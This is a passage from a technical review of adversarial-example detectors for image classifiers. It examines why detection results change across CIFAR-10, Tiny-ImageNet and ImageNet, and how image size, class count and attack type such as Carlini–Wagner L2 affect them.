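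The detectors also operate at very different false positive rates, so ranking them by detection rate is unfair. The testers set SFAD's thresholds for a false positive rate of 10%, but on Tiny-ImageNet the rate reached 16.4%. At 10%, SFAD would have caught fewer attacks, so the table understates its decline. NSS appears to lose little, but its false positive rate more than tripled. Against the L1 and L2 versions of PGD, it did no better than guessing, flagging 20% to 24% of attacked Tiny-ImageNet pictures and 22% of clean ones.

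Three of the four testers also designed SFAD, and three were among the designers of NSS, so they had an interest in how those two detectors performed. The results show no obvious favouritism, since SFAD came third on CIFAR-10 and fourth on Tiny-ImageNet, and NSS did far worse than in its designers' own tests. Still, people usually tune a detector better when they know it well, and the team say they did not optimise NIC's settings because it takes so much computation.

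### Rates of exactly 0% and 100%

LID detected none of the adversarial images from five of the 17 Tiny-ImageNet attacks, and KD+BU detected none from seven. The false positive rate was also zero in all of these cases, so the detector had classified every image as clean.

The training method probably explains the detection rate of 0%. KD+BU and LID both train on noisy copies labelled as clean, so about two thirds of their training pictures have that label. If the measurements barely differ between clean and adversarial pictures, the detector gives every picture a probability of about one third of being adversarial, and none reaches the usual threshold of one half. A lower threshold would have caught some attacks and raised some false alarms. A rate of 0% therefore means that the measurements were weak, but they may still have contained some information.

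These zeros explain only part of LID's decline. On the nine shared attacks where it detected at least some adversarial images on both datasets, its average detection rate still fell from 79% to 61%, and its false positive rate rose from 7% to 10%.

NIC's 100% detection rate on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to explain. It detected every image from all 17 white-box attacks and from four black-box attacks, which use only the classifier's outputs. One of those four just shifts and rotates the image. On CIFAR-10, NIC's detection rate against white-box attacks ranged from 44% to 100%. Aldahdooh and colleagues consider their NIC results largely consistent with the original paper and do not discuss the uniform 100%.

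One possible cause is that NIC memorised its training pictures. Its one-class SVMs measure the similarity of two pictures as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between their activations. The testers set γ to 1 for the SVMs that check each layer's activations, and used up to 5,000 numbers per layer. With that many numbers, d² can easily be large, and at d² = 20 the similarity is only about two billionths. An SVM with these settings may therefore classify every new picture as abnormal, attacked or not.

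A false positive rate measured on the training pictures would not reveal the problem. NIC's rate was between 9.99% and 10.12% on all four datasets, and 10% is also the share of training pictures that the testers allowed the final machine to leave outside its boundary. New pictures would usually produce more variation. This explanation is only a hypothesis. The same settings did not produce 100% on CIFAR-10, so if it is right, the much deeper Tiny-ImageNet network must also play a part. A test on new clean pictures could settle this. Without one, the result is poor evidence that NIC improves on larger pictures.

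DNR has no Tiny-ImageNet result because training its SVMs there took too much computation. The DNR paper describes the method as "less computationally demanding" than competing methods, but the computation needed to train SVMs grows quickly with the size of the training set. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10 and 20 times as many classes. The missing result shows that DNR is hard to scale up, but not whether it would detect attacks on larger images.

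### The missing CW2 attack

The suite includes a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises L∞ size, with κ = 0 and 200 steps, and a "high-confidence attack" (HCA) at settings of 8 and 16. It does not include CW2 in its ordinary form, with κ = 0.

Aldahdooh and colleagues define HCA as CW2 with a high κ, but elsewhere they say it minimises L∞ size. Its setting seems to be a limit on the perturbation rather than a value of κ, because the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 46.5% of pictures correctly at a setting of 8 but only 19.0% at 16. Raising a limit makes it easier for an attack to succeed, whereas raising κ makes it harder. The HCA results are therefore doubtful evidence even about high-confidence CW2.

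HopSkipJump is probably the closest substitute for ordinary CW2. It is a black-box attack that moves a misclassified picture back towards the original until it lies near the decision boundary. It fooled both classifiers on every picture. Each cell again gives the CIFAR-10 detection rate first.

| Detector | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | HCA, 8 | HCA, 16 | DeepFool | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 21% → 0% | 37% → 21% | 30% → 35% | 54% → 0% | 28% → 0% |
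| LID | 65% → 0% | 45% → 32% | 65% → 54% | 64% → 31% | 88% → 0% |
| NSS | 27% → 32% | 41% → 38% | 65% → 34% | 50% → 27% | 21% → 60% |
| Feature squeezing | 56% → 25% | 68% → 45% | 44% → 39% | 39% → 37% | 84% → 49% |
| MagNet | 13% → 8% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.4% → 0.2% | 57% → 1% | 0.6% → 8% |
| SFAD | 88% → 68% | 58% → 43% | 34% → 33% | 90% → 72% | 96% → 69% |
| NIC | 62% → 100% | 75% → 100% | 71% → 100% | 85% → 100% | 68% → 100% |

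Excluding NIC, the detection rate is lower on Tiny-ImageNet in 26 of the 30 comparisons. SFAD has the highest detection rate on both datasets against three of the five attacks, but it also has a higher false positive rate than most other detectors.

Feature squeezing's detection rate on HopSkipJump fell from 84% to 49% on Tiny-ImageNet, whereas its designers found only a fall from 100% to 91.5% for CW2 between CIFAR-10 and full ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet classifier may be responsible. It labels only 65% of clean pictures correctly, so filtering is likely to change its predictions on many of them. The detector then needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms near 5%, and misses more attacks. Ordinary CW2 was not tested, so it is unclear whether the same happens with the smallest white-box perturbations.

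The DeepFool figures also need caution. MagNet, which responds mainly to large perturbations, caught 57% of DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 but only 0.7% of FGSM images with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. Many of the DeepFool perturbations on CIFAR-10 were therefore probably much larger than the attack is supposed to produce. If the DeepFool perturbations on Tiny-ImageNet were closer to minimal, some of the apparent falls in detection come from a difference in the attack.

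### Natural scene statistics

Kherchouche, Fezza and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Natural Scene Statistics*, borrowed the NSS method from research on image quality. It rests on the observation that ordinary photographs, however different their subjects, have similar statistics once their local brightness and contrast are evened out. For each pixel value I, the detector computes

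Î = (I − μ) / (σ + c),

where μ and σ are the weighted mean and standard deviation in a 7 × 7 window around the pixel, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a patch of sky where σ is 1 grey level, a change of one level shifts Î by about 1. In grass where σ is 20, it shifts Î by only 0.05. The method is therefore most sensitive to perturbations in smooth regions.

In a clean photograph, a histogram of these values looks roughly like a bell curve. The detector fits it with a generalised Gaussian, a curve proportional to

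exp(−(|x|/α)^β),

where α sets the width and β the shape. A β of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and a smaller β gives a sharper peak and heavier tails. The detector then multiplies each value by its neighbour in four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) and fits an asymmetric version of the curve to each set of products. The first fit gives two numbers and each of the other four gives four, for a total of 18 per picture. An SVM separates clean from adversarial pictures using those 18 numbers.

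Larger images should help, because each fit uses more pixels. If the pixels were independent, the random error in each of the 18 numbers would be about seven times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But extra pixels do not reduce the variation between clean photographs. Aldahdooh and colleagues report that in the original tests on full ImageNet, NSS caught 84% of Carlini–Wagner attacks at a false positive rate of 6.2%. They call this limited success, but it is far better than any result they measured for NSS against such attacks on Tiny-ImageNet.

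Their results also conflict with a later paper on NSS, *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021). That paper reports that NSS detected all the Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 2.0%, and 98% on Tiny-ImageNet at 2.3%. In the comparison, NSS detected 32% to 38% of such images on Tiny-ImageNet, at a false positive rate of about 22%.

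Differences in the attacks could explain much of the gap in detection. Kherchouche and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ at 20 and 50 in their tests of the full defence, and say they tested the detector under the same conditions. Perturbations at those settings are larger than at κ = 0. Aldahdooh and colleagues also trained NSS on much larger perturbations, using PGD with limits from 8 to 128 grey levels. A detector trained mostly on large perturbations may miss small ones.

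Aldahdooh and colleagues blame the false alarms on noisy pictures in Tiny-ImageNet. But Kherchouche and colleagues used the same dataset and the same 18 numbers and had about a tenth as many false alarms. So noise alone cannot explain the false alarms, and the SVM's training must matter too.

### Denoisers: MagNet and HGD

MagNet, which Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, designed and tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Because it has practised only on clean pictures, it should reproduce them well and others badly. The detector flags a picture x if the reconstruction error

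E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

is too large, where ae(x) is the rebuilt picture.

A small L2 perturbation can barely change this error. Suppose that the autoencoder gets each colour value of a clean picture wrong by 5 grey levels on average (root mean square). For a CIFAR-10 picture with values from 0 to 1, the total error is about 1.09. Even if the autoencoder removes a CW2 perturbation completely, so that all of it appears in the error, the total rises only slightly. If the perturbation and the clean error are unrelated, their L2 sizes combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. With the perturbation size of 0.288 reported in *Feature Squeezing*, the total becomes √(1.09² + 0.288²) = 1.12, a rise of 3.5%. For ImageNet, the clean error would be 7.61 and the perturbation 0.666, a rise of only 0.4%. The error varies much more than that among clean pictures, because an autoencoder reproduces a plain wall more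 easily than a hedge.

The autoencoder may also copy the perturbation instead of removing it, so that even a large perturbation hardly changes the reconstruction error. That probably happened in the comparison, where MagNet caught less than 1% of FGSM images on either dataset with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. The threshold was also stricter than intended, giving false positive rates of 0.8% and 0.9% instead of the 5% the testers aimed for.

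Meng and Chen knew that small errors were a problem, so they added a second detector, which compares the classifier's probabilities for the original picture with those for the rebuilt one. They found it more sensitive to powerful attacks. MagNet also rebuilds every picture it does not flag before passing it to the classifier. According to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), this last step is the one meant to deal with small perturbations. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested only the reconstruction error, so their 1.2% on Tiny-ImageNet is a fair measure of that component but not of the whole defence.

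*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) addresses another weakness of denoising. An ordinary denoiser is trained to match the clean picture pixel by pixel, but a small remnant of the perturbation can grow from layer to layer inside the classifier and still produce a wrong label. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is trained to make the classifier respond to the denoised picture as it would to the clean one. HGD won a competition for defences at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and worked on classes absent from its training. But it is designed to restore the correct label, so its success does not show how well it would work as a detector.

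### Noise, content and cost

Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that detectors do poorly on harder datasets partly because noisy training images make clean and adversarial images harder to tell apart, and because distance-based methods such as LID fail in high dimensions. They also argue that classifiers rely on irrelevant parts of an image, such as the texture around an object, which small perturbations can easily disturb.

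Their comparison of CIFAR-10 with Tiny-ImageNet cannot separate the first three explanations, because picture size, number of classes and the classifier all change together. To support the argument about content, the team examined which regions of a picture influenced the classifier, but they show examples only from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A better test of content is available in their own results. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, has the same picture size and number of classes as CIFAR-10, and the team used small networks for both. NSS had a false positive rate of 0.5% on SVHN and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. MagNet's average detection rate was 40% on SVHN and 10% on CIFAR-10. The averages for the other detectors differed by up to nine points, some in each direction. Content can therefore change the results considerably without any change in resolution or class count. But KD+BU, LID,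 feature squeezing and SFAD all lost at least 15 points between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, more than any of them gained or lost between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. (The attack lists and classifiers differ slightly here too.)

The evidence on computing demands is more direct, since DNR took too much computation to train on Tiny-ImageNet and NIC took too much to tune. For full ImageNet, the team relied on figures from other papers. They cite feature squeezing's low detection rates for FGSM and BIM as evidence that it is weak on large images, although its designers found even lower rates on CIFAR-10.

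### Later comparisons on full ImageNet

Comparisons since 2024 include full ImageNet, with mixed results. *CausAdv* (2024) tested feature squeezing and three other defences on the same 6,000 attacked ImageNet pictures and found that most usually failed, especially against the Carlini–Wagner attack and Square, a black-box attack. But the paper attributes the results against these two attacks mainly to the attacks' low success rate. Many of the pictures therefore never fooled the classifier, and counting them as missed attacks makes the defences look worse than they are. Two of the four defences, Gaussian data augmentation and CutMix, are classifier training methods rather than detectors.

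*Provable Adversarial Detection* reports much better results. With a ResNet-18 classifier on full ImageNet, its best detector scored very high and the second-best was only 1% to 5% behind. At least two detectors can therefore do very well on large photographs against an oblivious attacker.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) includes the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its main comparison uses a different network for each dataset, but further tests of its own detector use the same four architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These further tests therefore avoid the difference in architecture between datasets, one of the main differences that complicate the results of Aldahdooh and colleagues.

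*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) has the setup closest to the missing CW2 test. It runs L2 versions of four attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, on both CIFAR-10 and full ImageNet. But it allows the Carlini–Wagner attack only 40 steps, compared with up to 200,000 in the original tests. Such a short search probably leaves perturbations well above the minimum size, and these may be easier to detect.

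The same paper notes that few detectors without mathematical guarantees have results on the full ImageNet dataset. It leaves ContraNet, a detector that reconstructs images with a generative network, out of its ImageNet tests because ContraNet does not scale that far, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* omits a competing detector for a similar reason. ImageNet comparisons therefore cover only detectors that are practical to run at that scale, and these may not be typical of detectors that work on CIFAR-10.

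## Experiments that vary resolution or the number of classes separately

A few experiments control for some of the differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by using the same photographs at several sizes or changing the number of classes at one size. Much of this evidence comes from a single detector, which looks for signs of an attack in an image's frequencies. Its results differ greatly between fixed-budget attacks and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack.

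### The Fourier detector

A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, from gradual changes across the whole picture to fine stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next. For one colour channel X of N × N pixels, the coefficient of the wave numbered (l, k) is

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n)·exp(−2πi(lm + kn)/N), with the sum over all pixels (m, n).

Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of a wave and whose phase gives its position. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) argue that an attack's changes look random pixel by pixel but alter the strengths of the waves systematically.

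Their detector has two versions. The input version uses the magnitudes from the three colour channels, which gives 3,072 numbers for a 32 × 32 picture. The feature-map version applies the same transform to the image classifier's activations at selected layers, which are also grids of numbers. In both versions, a standard statistical classifier learns to separate clean pictures from attacked ones. This can be a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers, or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees that compare individual numbers with thresholds.

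On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16 network as the target, the input version had an AUC of 0.997 against FGSM and 0.98 against BIM and PGD. Its AUC was only 0.61 against DeepFool and 0.56 against CW2. Most of the signal for BIM was in the middle frequencies. One middle band alone gave an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.54 for the lowest quarter of frequencies and 0.59 for the highest.

The input version does not use the classifier, so the number of classes can affect it only indirectly, through the images in those classes and the perturbations the attack produces. This helps separate the possible causes of a gap between datasets.

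### Image size with a thousand classes throughout

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tested the detector on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, with all 1,000 classes at every size. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same 32-pixel image size. The target network was always a WideResNet28-10, and AutoAttack's perturbation limit was 8 grey levels.

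The table gives their F1 scores for the input version with a random forest.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-32 | ImageNet-64 | ImageNet-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.7 | 97.7 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| BIM | 95.5 | 95.4 | 78.7 | 84.3 | 91.4 |
| PGD | 95.2 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 90.8 |
| AutoAttack | 96.3 | 96.8 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 85.5 |
| DeepFool | 49.5 | 51.8 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
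| CW2 | 53.8 | 64.2 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 54.0 |

All four fixed-budget attacks become easier to detect as the ImageNet pictures grow, while DeepFool and CW2 stay near guessing at every size.

F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. If a test has equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, as the published scores imply here, then

F1 = 2D / (1 + D + P),

where D is the detection rate and P the false positive rate. A coin toss scores 50% and a detector that flags everything scores 66.7%, although neither has any information. Since the paper also gives the share of missed attacks, the formula yields the false positive rate. In the next table, each cell gives the detection rate and then the false positive rate.

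| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-32 | ImageNet-64 | ImageNet-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100%, 10% | 100%, 10% | 88%, 36% | 96%, 36% | 97%, 17% |
| AutoAttack | 100%, 8% | 99.7%, 6% | 89%, 34% | 96%, 39% | 99%, 33% |
| CW2 | 57%, 56% | 90%, 90% | 52%, 52% | 54%, 54% | 59%, 59% |

For PGD, the detector catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms on larger images. For AutoAttack, nearly all the improvement is in detection. Even at 128 pixels, the detector wrongly flags a third of clean images, which would make it useless in practice.

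The full drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet appears at 32 pixels, and larger images recover part of it. An earlier test by the same group fits this pattern. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) ran the input version on CIFAR-10 and full-size ImageNet, using AutoAttack at 8 grey levels. F1 fell from 98.2 to 87.1, close to the 85.5 at 128 pixels. The paper reports detection accuracies of 100% and 99.3%, but these are detection rates, which don't count false positives. The F1 scores imply that the false positive rate rose from about 4% to 29%.

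Attacks on photographs of faces were also easier to detect at larger image sizes. The 2022 tests included CelebaHQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, with four hair colours as the classes. As the portraits grew from 32 to 64 and then 128 pixels, F1 for PGD rose from 69.0 to 91.7 and then 98.2, and the false positive rate fell from 32% to 4%.

The direction of the change agrees with the √n calculation for a perturbation of fixed size per value. A larger version of the same photograph is also smoother from one pixel to the next, so the clean picture probably masks the attack less at the frequencies where it shows. But the gain depends on the size of the perturbation. With AutoAttack limited to 1 grey level, the input version scored 50.3, 47.5 and 52.0 at the three ImageNet sizes, all close to guessing. The √n calculation assumes a detector that makes full use of the pixels, but the random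 forest apparently had only 1,200 attacked pictures to learn from, while the number of magnitudes rose from 3,072 to 49,152.

The feature-map version had little room to improve at 8 grey levels, since its F1 for PGD was above 99 at all three sizes. At 1 grey level, its F1 for AutoAttack was 89.2 at 32 pixels and 89.7 at 64, but fell to 80.6 at 128. The detection rate hardly changed, but the false positive rate rose from 16% to 38%. Larger images therefore do not help every version of the detector against every fixed-budget attack.

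Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and more thorough experiment of this kind in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, although they studied only attacks. They shrank high-resolution photographs to progressively smaller sizes and attacked several kinds of network, including some designed to resist attacks. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as image size increased.

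This helps explain why the two families of attack differ. As pictures grow, an attack with a fixed ε exceeds the necessary change by a wider margin, while a minimum-norm attack can change each value less. It also supports the idea that size itself contributes to the smaller CW2 changes on ImageNet. Earlier measurements had not isolated size, because they compared different photographs and networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of large pictures or the design of neural networks.

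They also found that the extra distortion needed to reach a chosen label was modest and shrank as the images got larger. Yet in Carlini and Wagner's tests, the gap in distortion between the easiest and hardest labels to reach was much wider on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet's thousand labels are a likelier explanation for that than the size of its images.

Shrinking photographs is an imperfect test of the effect of image size, because it also averages away camera noise and compression marks and packs more of the scene's detail into each pixel. A 32-pixel ImageNet picture therefore differs from a small crop of the original. The classifiers also differ in accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues report 87% on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100, but 66% and 77% on the reduced versions of ImageNet. They also train a new detector for each attack on each dataset, so their results show how well a detector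 can learn to recognise a known attack at each size, but not how well one trained on small pictures would work on large ones.

### From 224 to 512 pixels

All the reduced pictures in the Fourier tests are smaller than the usual ImageNet input. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, went beyond that input size with a different detector. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in many small steps. The detector works as follows:

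1. Run the model in reverse, so that the picture gradually becomes noise.
2. Run it forwards to rebuild the picture from that noise.
3. Give the rebuilt picture to a network trained to tell rebuilt clean pictures from rebuilt attacked ones.

The rebuilding only has to leave different traces in clean and attacked pictures, which the network can learn to recognise even if the attack remains.

The comparison used PGD with a limit of 1 grey level. Between 224 and 512 pixels, the AUC rose from 0.991 to 0.998 and the detection rate rose from 95.0% to 98.5%, while the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 2.6%. With about 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked test images at each size, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

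But the experiment used a different pretrained diffusion model for each size, and one may suit the task better. The number of rebuilding steps also affects accuracy. At 224 pixels, doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 raised accuracy from 93.2% to 96.1%, more than half the gain from moving to 512 pixels. With 250 steps, accuracy was only 53%. The experiment shows that this kind of detector can work well on very large pictures, but it is weaker evidence that size caused the improvement.

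With perturbations limited to 4 grey levels, the detector's accuracy for PGD rose from 95.4% on CIFAR-10 to 99.1% on 224-pixel ImageNet, while its accuracy for AutoAttack fell from 97.4% to 95.8%. Neither dataset was consistently harder for the detector, although the diffusion model, the classifier and the photographs also differed.

### CW2 is already a problem at 32 pixels

The input version of the Fourier detector cannot distinguish CW2 images from clean ones on CIFAR-10. In the 2022 tests, it flagged 57% of attacked images and 56% of clean ones. Its failure on ImageNet therefore can't be caused by larger images or more classes.

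The published scores imply that, on CIFAR-100, the random forest flagged 269 of 300 attacked pictures and 269 of 300 clean ones. On ImageNet, the implied counts at the three sizes were 155, 162 and 176 out of 300, again the same for attacked and clean pictures. Probably, the test sets contained each clean picture together with its attacked copy, and the forest classified both the same way. A tree's output changes only if a magnitude crosses one of its thresholds, and CW2's changes may be too small for that.

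These counts also show that the detector did no better on CIFAR-100, where F1 was 64.2, than on CIFAR-10, where it was 53.8. F1 rose because the detector flagged more pictures of both kinds. With logistic regression, F1 for CW2 on ImageNet-32 reached 66.6 because that detector flagged 299 of 300 pictures in each group.

Lorenz and colleagues also ran FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, on its own in the 2021 tests, and the same weakness appeared. With logistic regression, the input version had an F1 of 60 against FAB on both CIFAR-10 and full-size ImageNet, compared with 94 on CIFAR-10 and 82 on ImageNet against one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks.

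CW2 leaves traces inside some networks. On CIFAR-10, Harder and colleagues' feature-map version reached an AUC of 0.78 against it using magnitudes and 0.93 using phases. Most of the evidence was in the late layers. For DeepFool, which they say behaves similarly to CW2, the AUC with magnitudes rose from 0.62 in the first layers to 0.95 in the last. A perturbation that is almost invisible in the pixels still has to change the label, so its effect must grow as it passes through the network.

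Yet in the 2022 tests the feature-map version did little better than guessing against CW2, with F1 scores between 45 and 55 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and all three sizes of ImageNet. Several differences could explain this. Lorenz and colleagues used only magnitudes, attacked a different type of network and apparently trained on 1,200 pictures per attack, whereas Harder and colleagues had about 6,400 pairs. The choice of layers may also matter, but using late layers does not always help. When the group tested 13 layers of a WideResNet separately against FAB on CIFAR-10, F1 stayed between 45 and 58, even at the end of the network.

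Only the faces give a clear sign that CW2 becomes harder to detect as images get larger. At 32 pixels, the feature-map version with logistic regression flagged 62% of attacked faces and 42% of clean ones, which is already too weak to be useful. At 64 pixels, the rates were 49% and 47%.

The diffusion-based detector can detect CW2 in large photographs. At 224 pixels it caught 90.1% of CW2 images at a false positive rate of 12.4%, with an AUC of 0.959, its lowest against any attack. (The paper reports an AUC of 0.985 for DeepFool, but every figure in that row is identical to the one for a black-box attack, so one of the rows may be a copying error.) The team did not test CW2 at 512 pixels or on CIFAR-10, so these results cannot show how image size affects its detection. The detector also performed very poorly on attacks missing from its training, and its success against CW2 depends on training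 with CW2 examples.

### More classes at the same image size

The input version scores almost the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an F1 of 95.2 for PGD on both. When AutoAttack is limited to 1 grey level, the scores are still close, at 69.6 on CIFAR-10 and 70.8 on CIFAR-100. Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 therefore makes little difference to this detector.

Moving from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-32 lowers F1 for PGD to 78.8, but this also changes the source of the photographs. F1 is lower still, at 69.0, on the 32-pixel faces, which have only four classes, so detection can be poor even with few classes. The content of the images or the method used to shrink them is a more plausible cause, especially because this version of the detector never uses the classifier's labels.

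For the feature-map version, the scores rise with the number of classes. With a random forest, F1 for PGD was 95.9 on CIFAR-10, 98.7 on CIFAR-100 and 99.7 on ImageNet-32. The increase was larger for AutoAttack at 1 grey level, from 62.8 to 74.0 to 89.2 across the same three datasets. This may be because the same ε carries an ImageNet picture further past the decision boundary and so disturbs the later activations more. At 1 grey level, AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 56% of pictures, the CIFAR-100 network on 74% and the ImageNet-32 network on nearly all.

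Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, varied the number of classes more directly. Their detector, TRAIT, keeps copies of the classifier from successive stages of its training. It measures how far each copy's prediction is from the final network's and looks for unusual patterns in that sequence, having been trained only on clean images. The team trained a VGG-16 network on 20, 40, 60, 80 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and attacked it using FGSM and BIM with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. With the false positive rate set to 1%, TRAIT detected more than 98% of attacks in every case, and the number of classes had no notable effect.

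It also did about as well on Tiny-ImageNet. With a ResNet18 and the first 30 saved copies, it detected 96.4% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on Tiny-ImageNet at the same false positive setting. But a small effect would be hard to see in scores this close to 100%, and the tests with different numbers of classes did not include CW2. Adding classes from CIFAR-100 also adds training pictures, so even this experiment does not vary the number of classes alone.

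For CW2, the closest available comparison is Harder and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both used VGG-16 and 32-pixel pictures. The table includes the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a picture's activations are from the average for the nearest class, adjusted for how much activations normally vary.

| Detector | AUC for CW2, CIFAR-10 | AUC for CW2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
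| LID | 0.853 | 0.672 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.947 |
| Fourier, input magnitudes | 0.561 | 0.546 |
| Fourier, feature-map magnitudes | 0.777 | 0.930 |
| Fourier, feature-map phases | 0.933 | 0.840 |

With ten times as many classes, two detectors improve, two get worse and one stays near guessing. Some of these changes reflect different settings. For example, on CIFAR-100 the two feature-map versions used only the last activation layer for CW2 and replaced logistic regression with a support vector machine. That could account for much of the improvement in the version that uses magnitudes.

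LID's decline is more informative because it fits the suggestion that LID works less well when a batch contains too few pictures of the same class. Harder and colleagues kept the batch size at 100, so a CIFAR-100 picture would have only about one other picture of its class in the batch. LID's AUC fell for all five attacks, even though the image size was unchanged. Support for this explanation is limited because the team also reduced the number of neighbours from 20 to 10, and the classifier was less accurate on CIFAR-100 (72%) than on CIFAR-10 (83%).

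The number of classes may also change the attack itself. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), networks trained to distinguish more of the classes in MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 were generally easier to fool. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports the same for MNIST, even with the training set fixed at 10,000 images. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), reducing the classes from ten to six barely improved robustness, but reducing them to four or two improved it greatly. If extra classes bring the nearest decision boundary closer, CW2 needs a smaller perturbation, which would be harder to detect from the pixels. None of these experiments used more than ten classes or tested a detector, so the effect of moving from ten classes to a thousand is a guess.

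### Large photographs with only ten classes

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) kept ten classes and used larger photographs. Their detector was a small neural network attached to a middle layer of the classifier. They froze the classifier, made an adversarial copy of every training picture, and trained the small network to distinguish the copies from the originals.

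On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that reduced it below 10%. For larger images, the team randomly selected ten ImageNet classes, including palaces, bees and Persian cats. They used a VGG16 network trained on all of ImageNet but kept only its logits for those ten classes.

On the ImageNet subset, detection accuracy was at least 85% in every case but one. In the team's comparison of the five attacks tested, it was 89% for FGSM, 87% for BIM at 2 grey levels, 90% for an L2 version of BIM at an L2 size of 800 grey levels, 85% for L2 DeepFool and 91% for L∞ DeepFool. These are accuracies over equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, so the false positive rate cannot be worked out from them. But they show that a detector can work on large photographs when there are few classes.

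The exception was L2 BIM at an L2 size of 400, a root-mean-square change of about 1 grey level per value. A detector trained on that attack did no better than guessing, but one trained on the same attack at 1,200 reached 78% accuracy when tested at 400. The images therefore contained a usable signal that the first detector had failed to learn. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training on very subtle patterns. A similar failure could make other detectors seem unable to recognise small perturbations in large images when a different training set would have worked.

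The comparison only partly isolates resolution. The classifier changed from a residual network to VGG16, and the team did not tune the detector's design for ImageNet. Ten randomly chosen classes are also much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 120 dog breeds. The team wanted to avoid very similar classes because they would make the attacker's task too easy, so the attacks may have needed larger perturbations than on the full dataset.

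Metzen and colleagues did not test CW2. The nearest substitute is L2 DeepFool, which the detector recognised with 85% accuracy. DeepFool sometimes produced clearly visible distortions, so the team capped its change to any value at 6 grey levels. Even with this cap, some of its perturbations were probably far larger than CW2 would have needed. Training on small perturbations prepared the detector for larger ones much better than the reverse. A detector trained on L2 DeepFool had 84% accuracy against FGSM, whereas one trained on FGSM had only 61% against L2 DeepFool.

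## Detectors designed for large images or for the L2 attack

Many detectors were developed on small images, and other researchers later applied them to ImageNet. Some were instead designed around a property of large photographs or of CW2. A large photograph gives a detector far more neighbouring pixels to compare. CW2 stops just past the decision boundary, so slightly distorting the image often undoes the attack, and a second attack needs only a small step to change the label again.

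### Dependence between neighbouring pixels

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and small artificial changes disturb that similarity. Steganalysts use these disturbances to find hidden messages. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies two standard sets of steganalysis measurements to adversarial images.

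The smaller set, SPAM, starts by subtracting each pixel from the next one along a line. It then estimates how likely each difference is to follow the two before it:

M(x, y, z) = Pr(A₃ = x, given that A₂ = y and A₁ = z),

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are three successive differences. SPAM keeps only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7³ = 343 probabilities. It averages them once over the horizontal and vertical directions and once over the diagonals, for a total of 686 numbers per picture. In a patch of clear sky, a run of three zeros is common. If an attack raises one pixel there by a single grey level, the run becomes 0, 1, −1, which is rarer in clean pictures.

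The larger set, the spatial rich model (SRM), predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and counts the patterns in the prediction errors. It produces 34,671 numbers per picture.

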